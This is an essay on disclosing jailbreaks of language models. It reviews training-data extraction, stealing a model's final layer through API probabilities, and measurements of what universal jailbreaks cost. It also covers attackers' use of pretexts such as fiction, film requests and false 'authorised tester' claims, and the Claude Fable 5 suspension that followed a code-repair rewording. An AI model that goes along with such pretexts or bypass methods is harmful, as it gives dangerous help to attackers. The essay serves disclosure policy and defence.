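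Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023. The team understood what it was on 31 July, sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, and published 90 days later, on 28 November. By then the attack no longer worked, according to SecurityWeek. The team had said that OpenAI could either train the model to refuse such requests or filter them out.

This was a good result for a 90-day embargo, but the team did not call it a fix, because ChatGPT had still memorised a lot of its training data and they expected that quite different attacks might extract it. Their caution looks justified, since the later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), presents two attacks that recover thousands of training examples from popular closed models.

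The embargo could also have failed because several other researchers came across the same odd behaviour in early August, weeks before OpenAI heard about it, and at least one posted about it publicly. They didn't realise that the text was training data. If one of them had, the attack would have been public before the company could prepare.

The second case concerned the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out the final layer of some closed models by sending ordinary queries. A language model ends by turning an internal list of $h$ numbers into a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary, and it does this by multiplying the list by a fixed grid of numbers, $W$:

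$$\text{scores} = W \cdot (\text{internal list}).$$

The vocabulary, of size $l$, is much bigger than the internal list, of length $h$. In Meta's LLaMA models, for instance, $l$ is 32,000 while $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192. Whatever the question, every set of scores is a combination of the same $h$ columns of $W$. Someone who collects more than $h$ sets will therefore find that the extra ones are combinations of those they already have, and can work out $h$ from the point at which this happens. On Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a known $h$ of 2,048, the number of independent patterns stopped growing at 2,048. More algebra recovers $W$, apart from some ambiguity that no such attack can remove.

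*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes an attack that extracted the whole final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For GPT-3.5, the researchers spent under $200 to learn only the hidden dimension, $h$, and estimated that extracting the layer would cost under $2,000. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting any layers from its models, had the company confirm the results, and then deleted the data. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response.

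The attack depended on those interfaces letting programmers see the probabilities the model assigned to certain words, or adjust them with a setting called a logit bias. A company can restrict such features without retraining anything, which makes this repair closer to removing a weakness than anything OpenAI did about memorised text. But Carlini and colleagues describe the changes as preventing the attack or making it more expensive, and their paper also covers a variant for interfaces that show no probabilities.

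A universal jailbreak differs from both cases on several points that matter for a repair:

| | Training data (2023) | Final layer (2024) | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack relied on | One odd kind of request | Optional features for programmers | Gaps in learned refusals |
| Who had to act | OpenAI | Each company offering the features | Every developer whose model it works on |
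| How anyone knows it worked | Exact match with text on the web | Comparison with the true values | Somebody judges whether the answer is harmful |
| What legitimate users lose | Almost nothing | Some flexibility | Answers to questions that resemble the attack |
| What remains afterwards | Memorised text | A more expensive attack, in some cases | The gaps nobody has found |

The effect on users probably mattered most. OpenAI could stop answering a strange request that hardly anyone needed, and the interface features mattered only to some programmers. Jailbreaks that use role-play, fiction or translation are much harder to fix, because millions of people use chatbots for those things. If a researcher can describe her attack by some feature that legitimate requests seldom have, she has a reasonable chance of a quick and fairly durable repair.

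### How strong safeguards are now

Three organisations have used different methods to measure how hard recent models are to jailbreak. The AI Security Institute found that safeguards had become harder to break over several generations of models, and 0DIN, a security vendor, found the same for successive Claude models. FAR.AI compared four models at a single point in time and found that the strongest was far harder to jailbreak than the weakest.

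The AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its first trends report, published in late 2025, it said that every system it had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But over several generations of models, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported. In 2026 they spent six hours on one for GPT-5.5, which is in the same range. That jailbreak also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many steps, according to *Policy Pulse*.

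Time is a sensible measure because attackers also have to spend it, but these hours were worked by a few very skilled people. An amateur might need weeks or give up. A company might need days or weeks to train a classifier, so a single expert who needs only several hours could find new jailbreaks faster than the company could block them one method at a time.

FAR.AI measured money. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its staff broke known jailbreaks down into their basic components and wrote software to recombine them automatically. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and the score was the estimated cost of finding one with FAR.AI's tools. These were the results on 29 July 2026:

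| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | $58 for one covering every area tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found, probably over $14,000 |

Some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes of searching. FAR.AI presents its figures as a minimum standard and admits that they make the models look safer than they are, because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. With expert help, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose about tenfold. The results for the two strongest models also cover only the attacks that FAR.AI ran. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.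 (Gleave runs FAR.AI, and their figure of dozens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks appears to come from FAR.AI's comparison.) The announcement also doesn't include how many legitimate requests each model refuses, so readers can't tell how much the extra protection inconveniences Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers.

The third measure comes from 0DIN, a vendor that runs a bug bounty for AI flaws and sells a scanning tool, so it benefits when companies worry about jailbreaks. It keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tries all of them on each new model. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or define "worked", so readers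 can't convert these counts into success rates.

If the trend is real, it is good evidence that Anthropic blocks jailbreak methods as well as individual examples, at least from one model to the next. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks that nobody has catalogued. A developer can train against known jailbreaks, so a model could resist all of them and still be vulnerable to a new one. Hall expected the count to rise once researchers regained access to Fable 5.

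These measurements also weaken the idea that companies mainly need more time. The components in FAR.AI's toolkit and the jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue were already known when the companies released these models. Two of the four developers in FAR.AI's test had blocked the known attacks. An extra month of embargo would hardly explain the gap between $58 and $14,000. FAR.AI attributes the stronger results to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence.

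### Google's case against quick fixes

Google excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty on the grounds that they need long-term work, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class, and say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn about a jailbreak. Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "fix". Google is right if a fix means removing the weakness, which no company claims to have done. In a statement on Fable 5 that Hall quotes, Anthropic says it suspects that perfect resistance is currently impossible for any provider. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are describing a way to block a method. Their claim is plausible because engineers can use a handful of examples to generate thousands of similar ones for training, and a well-trained classifier should then recognise variants that nobody has reported. How well this works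 depends on how broad the class is. A few examples may be plenty to block all requests in one particular code, but they probably aren't enough to block all uses of fiction to disguise a harmful request, and a classifier trained to do that will block a lot of fiction.

FAR.AI's comparison supports Gleave's side on the practical question. Known kinds of attack worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but not on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and FAR.AI says that for every weakness it found, some other company already has a defence running in its product. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this evidence would be stronger if it came from another organisation. Still, Google can match its competitors without solving jailbreaks in general.

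### When there is nothing to patch

Maple and colleagues argue that responsible disclosure works differently for benchmarks, which are standard tests that compare systems, because a benchmark's results are public claims about how several systems perform, not a report of a single defect. A company can block a specific prompt that gets past its safeguards, but it has no equivalent response to a finding that its model gives unsafe answers more often than a competitor's.

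For their own benchmark, they put 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, to eight open-weight models, first directly and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap. The three smaller models got worse by about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones barely changed on average. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The team warns that its automatic judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

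With an ordinary bug, the vendor gets the full details first and the public gets them later. For a benchmark, Maple and colleagues want to keep the exact prompts from developers as well as the public. Developers would learn in general terms how their models failed, while authorised auditors and trusted researchers could inspect the prompts under controlled conditions. A developer that had the prompts could train its model to score well on them next time without making it any more resistant to other attacks. That would repeat the problem with patch-and-reveal and also make the test useless for everyone else.

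On this view, an embargo has little purpose because no repair would make the results safe to release. Maple and colleagues instead decide how much detail to publish, treating each decision as irreversible and judging it by the worst realistic harm. They published overall grades and gaps for each model but withheld each model's results for particular kinds of harm, partly because the measurements weren't yet accurate enough to publish with margins of error, and partly because showing which model is weakest on weapons would help attackers choose a target. Providers still get notice, but since all eight models were open-weight, a provider could decline publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

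The main objection is that a developer with only a general description has much less to work with. Developers already know that models can be vulnerable to role-play, for example, and engineers need sample prompts to train a classifier. The answer is probably to give developers new examples of the same technique and keep the test prompts secret.

Most academic jailbreak papers fall between these two kinds of finding. They present a method, which a company may be able to block, and a table of success rates for several models, which is in effect a small benchmark. A researcher could reasonably put a conventional embargo on the working prompts but immediately publish the general finding that models of this kind remain vulnerable. Withholding that finding until a company fixed the vulnerability would mean waiting indefinitely, and customers would have to decide whether to rely on a chatbot without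 knowing about it.

### What an embargo can buy

If the company will only block the example prompts, a few days of notice is enough. That notice protects the public from people who copy prompts out of the paper, and the researcher can get most of the same protection by leaving the prompts out. A longer wait withholds the findings from other researchers without making the method less useful to anyone who understands it.

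A longer embargo makes the most sense when the fix is to block the method. Between 30 and 90 days should give a company that takes the report seriously time to train a classifier and measure its effect on harmless requests. The researcher should ask for some sign that this is happening, such as a named contact and a target date, and test unreported variants before publishing. If the company has sent only an automatic reply after a month, further delay is unlikely to help.

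Companies cannot remove the weakness behind most jailbreaks within an ordinary embargo, so a researcher who waits for a fix might never publish. The exception is an attack that depends on a feature the company can restrict, as in the final-layer case. For other attacks, the researcher can publish a general account on the normal schedule and hold back the most dangerous details until the company retires the affected model or shows that a newer one resists the attack. She then has to decide whether those details would help attackers more than defenders.

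## Whether a published attack helps attackers or defenders more

In 2023 Zou and colleagues argued that releasing their suffix attack added little harm for the time being, because hand-written jailbreaks already circulated and any dedicated team would find the method anyway. The three years of evidence since then cover academic use better than criminal use. Academics cite the code they build on, but most of what outsiders know about criminals comes from accounts that companies caught or servers left unsecured by mistake.

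### What defenders built on the suffix attacks

The attack's suffixes looked like gibberish, which made them easier to detect. A language model can estimate how probable a piece of text is, so a filter can use one to block text that hardly anyone would write. SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues (2023), instead makes several copies of each request, randomly changes a few characters in each, and follows the majority result. A model can still answer an ordinary question with a few typos, but the typos usually stop a suffix from working. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM cut the attack's success rate to below 1% on several popular models. They published in October, about ten weeks after the attack came out. Having the attack's code probably helped them, because testing a defence like this takes many suffixes.

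The attack also became a standard test. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, combines a set of harmful requests with known attacks, including the suffix search, so people who propose defences can measure them against the same attacks. On the website of the security company Gray Swan, Kolter and his co-authors wrote that their paper had set off a "gold rush" of research and more than 400 citations in under a year. They also mention many teams that improved the attack.

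Much of the defensive work turned out to be narrow because defenders had learned to stop published attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) describes tests of defences that had held automated, single-message attacks to single-digit success rates. People attacking the same defences by hand over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench's requests. The testers then released 2,912 prompts from 537 of these conversations, with a guide to tactics from dozens of commercial tests. The release gives defenders a more realistic test, but it also gives everyone else prompts and tactics to copy.

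Published attacks have also let outsiders check companies' claims without relying on the companies' own tests. Kolter's group broke Llama Guard on the day of its release with a search method it already had. FAR.AI used known techniques to compare four models in 2026, and a company whose safeguards lag has little reason to publish such a comparison itself. A FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that more capable models resist attacks only slightly better, so customers can't assume that a stronger model is much harder to jailbreak.

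The AI Security Institute depends less than most testers on attacks published by others. Its testers, who work with the companies, have automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to the institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. Few other organisations have that kind of access, so most independent checks will keep using published attacks.

### What attackers have used

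In January 2025 Google's security staff reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini, but that none had developed novel techniques, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Computer Weekly reported a "handful" of low-effort attempts with public jailbreak prompts. One group pasted such prompts into Gemini and added its own coding request. Gemini produced a short script for converting data between formats, but refused when the group asked for the same thing in a different programming language. This is the clearest case on record of attackers using published jailbreak material, and the material they used was finished prompts.

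A year later, hackers were still mostly pretending to be somebody else. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese group, APT31, that posed as a security researcher trying out a tool. Another Chinese group triggered Gemini's safety systems, and the model refused its forbidden requests. Google's analysts also found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial ones. As of February 2026, they had not seen state hackers or propagandists gain any breakthrough capability.

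Some attackers do use other people's published code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators concluded that none of the cyber operations depended on a technique new to defenders, but several ran on PentAGI or similar public software, which organises AI agents to carry out a break-in step by step. PentAGI is a tool for testing computer security and is unrelated to getting past chatbot refusals, but its use in these operations is evidence against the argument that criminals won't bother with published code.

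Attackers can also skip jailbreaking. Blue41, a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, points out that anyone can download capable open-weight models with the safeguards already removed. Analysts at the security firm Flashpoint think that criminals now run such models on their own machines. A published jailbreak for ChatGPT doesn't help an attacker who needs only the level of help these models can give.

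### Boko Haram and the Russian speaker

Barton-Cooper and Gleave begin their case for reform by citing reports that the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots, and by noting that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

The Boko Haram reports come from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that foreign trainers, some with links to Islamic State, had brought laptops to the camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught commanders to write prompts and get past refusals. Both factions set up special units that managed accounts on several platforms. Users asked their trainers for help when a chatbot refused and moved to another account when a company closed one.

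One commander told Juelich that trained users respond to refusals by saying "they need it for a movie or something like that," according to ADF's *AI-Enhanced Terrorism Already Showing Up in Nigeria*. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025), an academic survey of tricks that need no technical skill and circulate in online communities, includes pretending to write fiction among its methods. Islamic State supporters also share such tricks. Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism got into a technical forum where supporters taught each other to get around AI safeguards, Dnews reported in *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»* ("Just ask Grok"), using Al Jazeera's material.

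Juelich did not measure how much the chatbots improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that they enabled any attack that would not otherwise have happened. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better use of small units. They also used it to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that fighters could jump trenches. Eight fighters made the jump and eighteen died in training, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. One man told Juelich that they believed AI knew everything, so some of the credit may reflect enthusiasm. Most terrorist groups keep using proven methods. Guns and several types of bomb account for over 80% of attacks in the past decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

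The Russian case is probably the one described in Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*. A Russian speaker who posed online as an American patriot accidentally left his working files exposed, and the company's researchers read them. He had told Gemini that he was an authorised security tester. The program saved this claim in a notes file that it reloaded at the start of every session, so he didn't have to repeat the lie. He used Gemini to write posts, run servers and guess passwords. He got into 29 website administrator accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets.

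Trend Micro also counts his roughly 17,000 Telegram subscribers as a result of the jailbreak, which can't be right, since he opened the channel in 2021 and adopted AI only in September 2025. The researchers themselves describe the financial results as limited. (Barton-Cooper and Gleave may instead have meant the accounts that OpenAI (2025) banned for malware work and linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups.)

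Nobody seems to have documented a criminal or armed group using a method from an academic jailbreak paper. This is some evidence that suffix attacks are not widely misused, because a request that ends in gibberish stands out in a company's records, and Google or Anthropic would probably have noticed a lot of them. It is much weaker evidence about hand-written methods. A company sees only the misuse it catches on its own platform, and it has good reason not to publicize a method that worked. A trick can also spread from a paper to a forum to a training camp without anyone along the way knowing where it came from, and nobody has traced where Boko Haram's trainers learned theirs.

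### What a jailbreak unlocks now

In 2023, Kolter's live demonstration gave his audience only advice on starting a car without its key. In 2026, the same kind of access can give an attacker a capable assistant for breaking into computers. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude through stolen access keys in a month-long campaign and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The targets included political parties and media organisations. The activist also built a search engine for exposing people linked to a political movement. Anthropic's investigators say that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people even a year earlier. They have some interest in making their company's product sound powerful, though publishing this is probably embarrassing for the company.

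Google's analysts have also changed their assessment. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive and were deploying malware that used AI while it ran. By May 2026, the group was describing "industrial-scale" use.

The evidence on weapons is weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that jailbroken models "may already be able to help" with chemical or biological weapons. Some former Boko Haram members said they were willing to use such weapons, but Juelich found that Boko Haram's use of AI remains conventional. According to The Decoder, some researchers think chatbots mostly make existing knowledge easier to find, and worry more about specialised models for the life sciences.

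Attackers who want help from a capable model have to get past its safeguards. Another paper on jailbreaking Grok 4.5 gives them little, because known techniques already work on it cheaply. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 using those techniques, so a paper with a new method that works on those models and that anyone can copy would give attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. Zou and colleagues' argument that other jailbreaks already circulate is therefore weakest for the best-defended models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5 or its Mythos models and partly credits their safeguards, but Fable 5 had been available only since June, with an interruption.

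### How much protection silence buys

Suppose a university team finds a jailbreak and keeps quiet about it. The silence protects people only until an attacker finds the method independently. If the chance of this is $r$ each week, attackers will still lack the method after $k$ weeks with probability $(1-r)^k$. Adding up these probabilities over $n$ weeks of silence gives the expected number of protected weeks:

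$$1+(1-r)+\dots+(1-r)^{n-1}=\frac{1-(1-r)^n}{r}.$$

Nobody knows $r$ for any real jailbreak, so these two values are invented:

| Weeks of silence | Protected weeks if r = 10% | Protected weeks if r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 13 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| 26 | 9.4 | 23.0 |
| No end date | 10 | 100 |

The first month of an embargo gives almost a full month of protection whether attackers have a 1% or a 10% chance each week of finding the attack themselves. A researcher who doesn't know how close attackers are should therefore still wait that long if the danger is serious and the company is responding. The companies had about three days in 2023. After the first month, the value of waiting depends heavily on the attackers' weekly chance. Doubling a 13-week embargo adds less than two weeks of protection if that chance is 10%, but nearly 11 if it is 1%.

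The formula assumes that attackers don't have the method at the start. If there is an even chance that they do, every figure in the table halves. It also assumes that all protection ends at the first discovery. This undervalues silence, because one gang that keeps a method to itself does less damage than a paper that everyone can read. And $r$ won't stay constant, because a conference talk, a related paper or a change in the company's filters can point others towards the method.

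An attacker can use any jailbreak that works as well as the one a research team found. If a model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks, somebody will find one very soon even if nobody ever rediscovers the team's, so withholding it offers almost no protection.

The formula also leaves out the harm that delaying publication does to defenders. During the embargo, other companies with the same weakness and customers choosing between chatbots don't have the information. If the notified company has neither addressed the weakness nor retired the model by the end of the embargo, publication is as dangerous as it would have been at the start.

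### Rediscovery in software and in chatbots

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla argued that finding and publishing software flaws is worthwhile only if attackers would probably have found them anyway. Publishing a flaw produces a patch but also alerts attackers, and many users patch late or never. He examined records of published flaws and could not show that years of bug-hunting had made flaws noticeably scarcer. This suggested that the supply was large and that any one flaw might have stayed hidden for a long time.

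When others are likely to rediscover a software flaw, that is a reason to publish it, because a patch removes a danger that was coming anyway. For a jailbreak that nobody can fix, likely rediscovery shows only that secrecy won't last. Rescorla doubted that finding and fixing software flaws noticeably shrinks the supply of them, and his doubt applies at least as strongly to a chatbot with hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

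In 2026 software maintainers argued about rediscovery again on the oss-security mailing list, because so many people were finding bugs with language models. Stanley, who was tempted to give up embargoes for such bugs, also worried that chatbot companies may train on users' conversations, so one researcher's unpublished finding might turn up in a chatbot's answer to someone else. Dahlman (2026) replied that the list limits embargoes to 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a large model.

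Dahlman also thought that the cost of finding a bug matters more than whether somebody used a language model to find it. Anyone can repeat a search that ran on a small free model on a desktop computer, but few can repeat one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars. He added that dropping embargoes would not speed up repairs, because maintainers would have to interrupt other work more often. Three weeks later, Coopersmith (2026) noted that the developers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run the internet's address system seemed to agree with Stanley.

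Dahlman's test works well for jailbreaks because FAR.AI has already put prices on them. If standard tools can find an equivalent for $58, as they could for Grok 4.5, others can rediscover the attack within days, and a long embargo is hard to justify. But if the same search would cost more than $14,000 and might still fail, $r$ is probably small, and a few months of silence could delay attackers for nearly that long. These prices will fall, though. Finding the suffix attack in 2023 took specialists, and several organisations have since automated the search for jailbreaks.

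### The trade in undisclosed jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks reach paying customers long before the public. The vendor 0DIN buys jailbreak reports from finders and sells access to them. Its *Public Disclosures* page showed 92 reports and a count of 767 more that only customers could read. It advertised "hundreds of days of early access" to the same reports that AI companies use to fix their models. According to 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Educational Research Document" Tactic*, customers also get the full prompts, variants of them and signatures for detecting them. The public entries describe each trick in a sentence or two, without the prompts.

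Selling reports to subscribers before publication helps some customers. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model can test it against the unpublished prompts and block them without waiting for the model's developer. But a delay of hundreds of days is far longer than a normal embargo, and every subscriber is another possible leak. Suppose that selling a report raises the weekly chance of attackers getting the method from 1% to 3%. Then 26 weeks without publication give an average of 18 weeks of protection instead of 23. Academics and the public also have to wait, and they may be the most likely to point out that a company has left something unrepaired.

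Criminals would like to read such reports. Anthropic describes a data thief who apparently collected bug-bounty submissions to plan attacks, and who claimed to have earned legitimate bounties from two companies he was also extorting. Another criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its access keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

The security company BI.ZONE examined more than 7,400 posts about AI on criminal forums and Telegram channels and found that jailbreaking was one of the main interests. The existence of services such as Xanthorox suggests that many buyers would rather pay for a chatbot that already complies than learn how to jailbreak one.

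### Code, prompts, method and result

Researchers often talk about publishing an attack as one decision, but a jailbreak paper contains four things that they can release separately:

| What the researcher releases | What it gives attackers | What it gives defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Fresh attacks for anyone who can run it | Unlimited examples for training classifiers and testing repairs |
| Working prompts | Something to paste until the company blocks it | An exact check of the reported success rate |
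| General method | A usable attack if the method is a simple trick, otherwise weeks of work | A warning to every developer with the same weakness |
| Bare result | A hint about which model to try | Grounds for customers and regulators to question the company |

Documented attackers mostly paste prompts or invent pretexts, so working prompts are the part of a published attack that helps them most. Withholding prompts also hurts defenders less than withholding other details would, because researchers can still share the prompts privately with companies, reviewers and other academics.

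The effect of releasing code is harder to judge. The 2023 release probably helped defenders more than criminals, because the strings were easy to filter, making them took some skill, and criminals had simpler tricks that worked. It also led to defences and a standard test for researchers. Code that reliably beats the best-defended models would differ on each of these points, and PentAGI's popularity suggests that criminals would use it once somebody had packaged it well. Researchers could at first give such code only to the affected companies, government testers and other academics who can show who they are.

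A general description of an attack does the least harm when the method is an algorithm, because an attacker still has to build it. But anyone who reads about a pretext, such as telling a chatbot that you are making a film, can use it without further instructions. If such a pretext still works on a well-defended model, the researcher has to be vague about the method as well as the prompts, at least until the company has trained a classifier on it.

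Researchers can almost always publish the bare result immediately. Attackers can learn from it which model to try, but they can already learn that from FAR.AI's published prices or by asking a few chatbots the same question.

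## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is: the Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models then on sale, after officials heard that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic thought the bypass was trivial. A pseudonymous researcher called Pliny had separately claimed in public to have jailbroken the same model. Although neither Pliny nor the Amazon team was a university group, the case matters to academics because a jailbreak report can now lead a government to act, and the government may consider the finding much more serious than the company does.

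### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, could use it. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

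Pliny, who is known for jailbreaking new models soon after their release, then announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic disputed the claim. People can disagree about such a claim even when they agree on what happened. In the everyday sense, getting a single forbidden answer counts as a jailbreak, but Anthropic had claimed only that its testers had not found a universal one. Three weeks later, it still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor.

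The Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, they reworded a security exercise as a request to repair code. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the report, but Anthropic has not explained how.

*American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, a commentator's post, quotes Anthropic's complaint that the government directive it received at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June gave no specific details of the national security concern. The Commerce Department had put the company's Fable and Mythos models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.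 It objected that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to make it look weak. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards. Officials may therefore have worried about foreigners using the underlying model at all, and the Amazon report may have prompted them to act on that worry, but this is guesswork.

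### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same things. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

This is a good answer to whether Amazon's researchers obtained anything dangerous, because an attacker who can get the same help from a free model gains nothing by bypassing Fable 5. It is a weaker answer to what else the technique might have unlocked, because a technique that works on easy flaws may or may not work on hard ones. Anthropic's post also doesn't explain how the comparison was run. If the testers pointed each weaker model at the faulty code, they gave it a much easier job than searching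 a whole program.

Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed none of the model's unusual abilities, and attributed this to how it sets its classifiers. It deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through. It calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of it.

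In early July Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking in, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can tell who is legitimate |
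| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though some blocks will occur by mistake |

Finding a vulnerability can fall into either of the middle two categories, depending on what other companies' models can do at the time. So a researcher who gets Fable 5 to find a vulnerability cannot tell from the answer alone whether her jailbreak is serious or trivial. To find out, she has to give the same code to several weaker models, which takes an afternoon and would make her report much more useful.

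Katie Moussouris thought "jailbreak" was the wrong word because Amazon's researchers had only asked the model to repair code, according to The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*. She wrote that security staff need models that do this well because "defense improves when defenders find the same bugs attackers find and fix them faster."

Her objection is persuasive about the harm, but it doesn't settle what counts as a jailbreak. If a jailbreak is an input that gets help the safeguards exist to block, a polite request in plain English can be one. Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to block a large share of such requests, but only as a precaution, which is why Anthropic called the case borderline. A definition that required trickery would be worse, because it would exclude simple rewordings, which criminals in documented cases mostly use.

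Other critics blamed both sides. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor "at most" and thought the American response was disproportionate, but noted that Anthropic's own chief executive had encouraged people to think of Mythos as a cyberweapon. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* called the official justification flimsy and accused the government of not understanding what a jailbreak is.

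Barton-Cooper and Gleave use the episode differently, as an example of how even limited jailbreaks in high-risk subjects are dangerous, though they call this jailbreak "alleged". If Anthropic's comparison is right, the episode is a poor example of dangerous help and better evidence that a limited jailbreak can have very large political consequences.

### Fixing something the company thought harmless

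Although Anthropic considered the behaviour low-risk, it worked with the government to train a new classifier to block it. The company reported that the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier blocks one method but leaves the underlying weakness in place. The repair took at most 18 days, the time between the directive and the lifting of the controls, while the model was off the market and officials were waiting. This is one of the few public figures for how long such a repair takes, and a university team's report would rarely get the same attention.

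The government's testers may not have thought the repair was urgent. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, the new classifier looks partly like a concession to get the controls lifted. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the change that ended the standoff as a single filter tuned to one technique.

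Much of the effect fell on programmers. Anthropic admitted that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's return and fallout* reported complaints within days that the model had got worse, with coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions refused. The biology refusals probably had another cause, since the new classifier was for cybersecurity. Fable 5 became less useful to anyone who wanted it to repair insecure code, and the people the classifier blocked could get the same help from Kimi K2.7.

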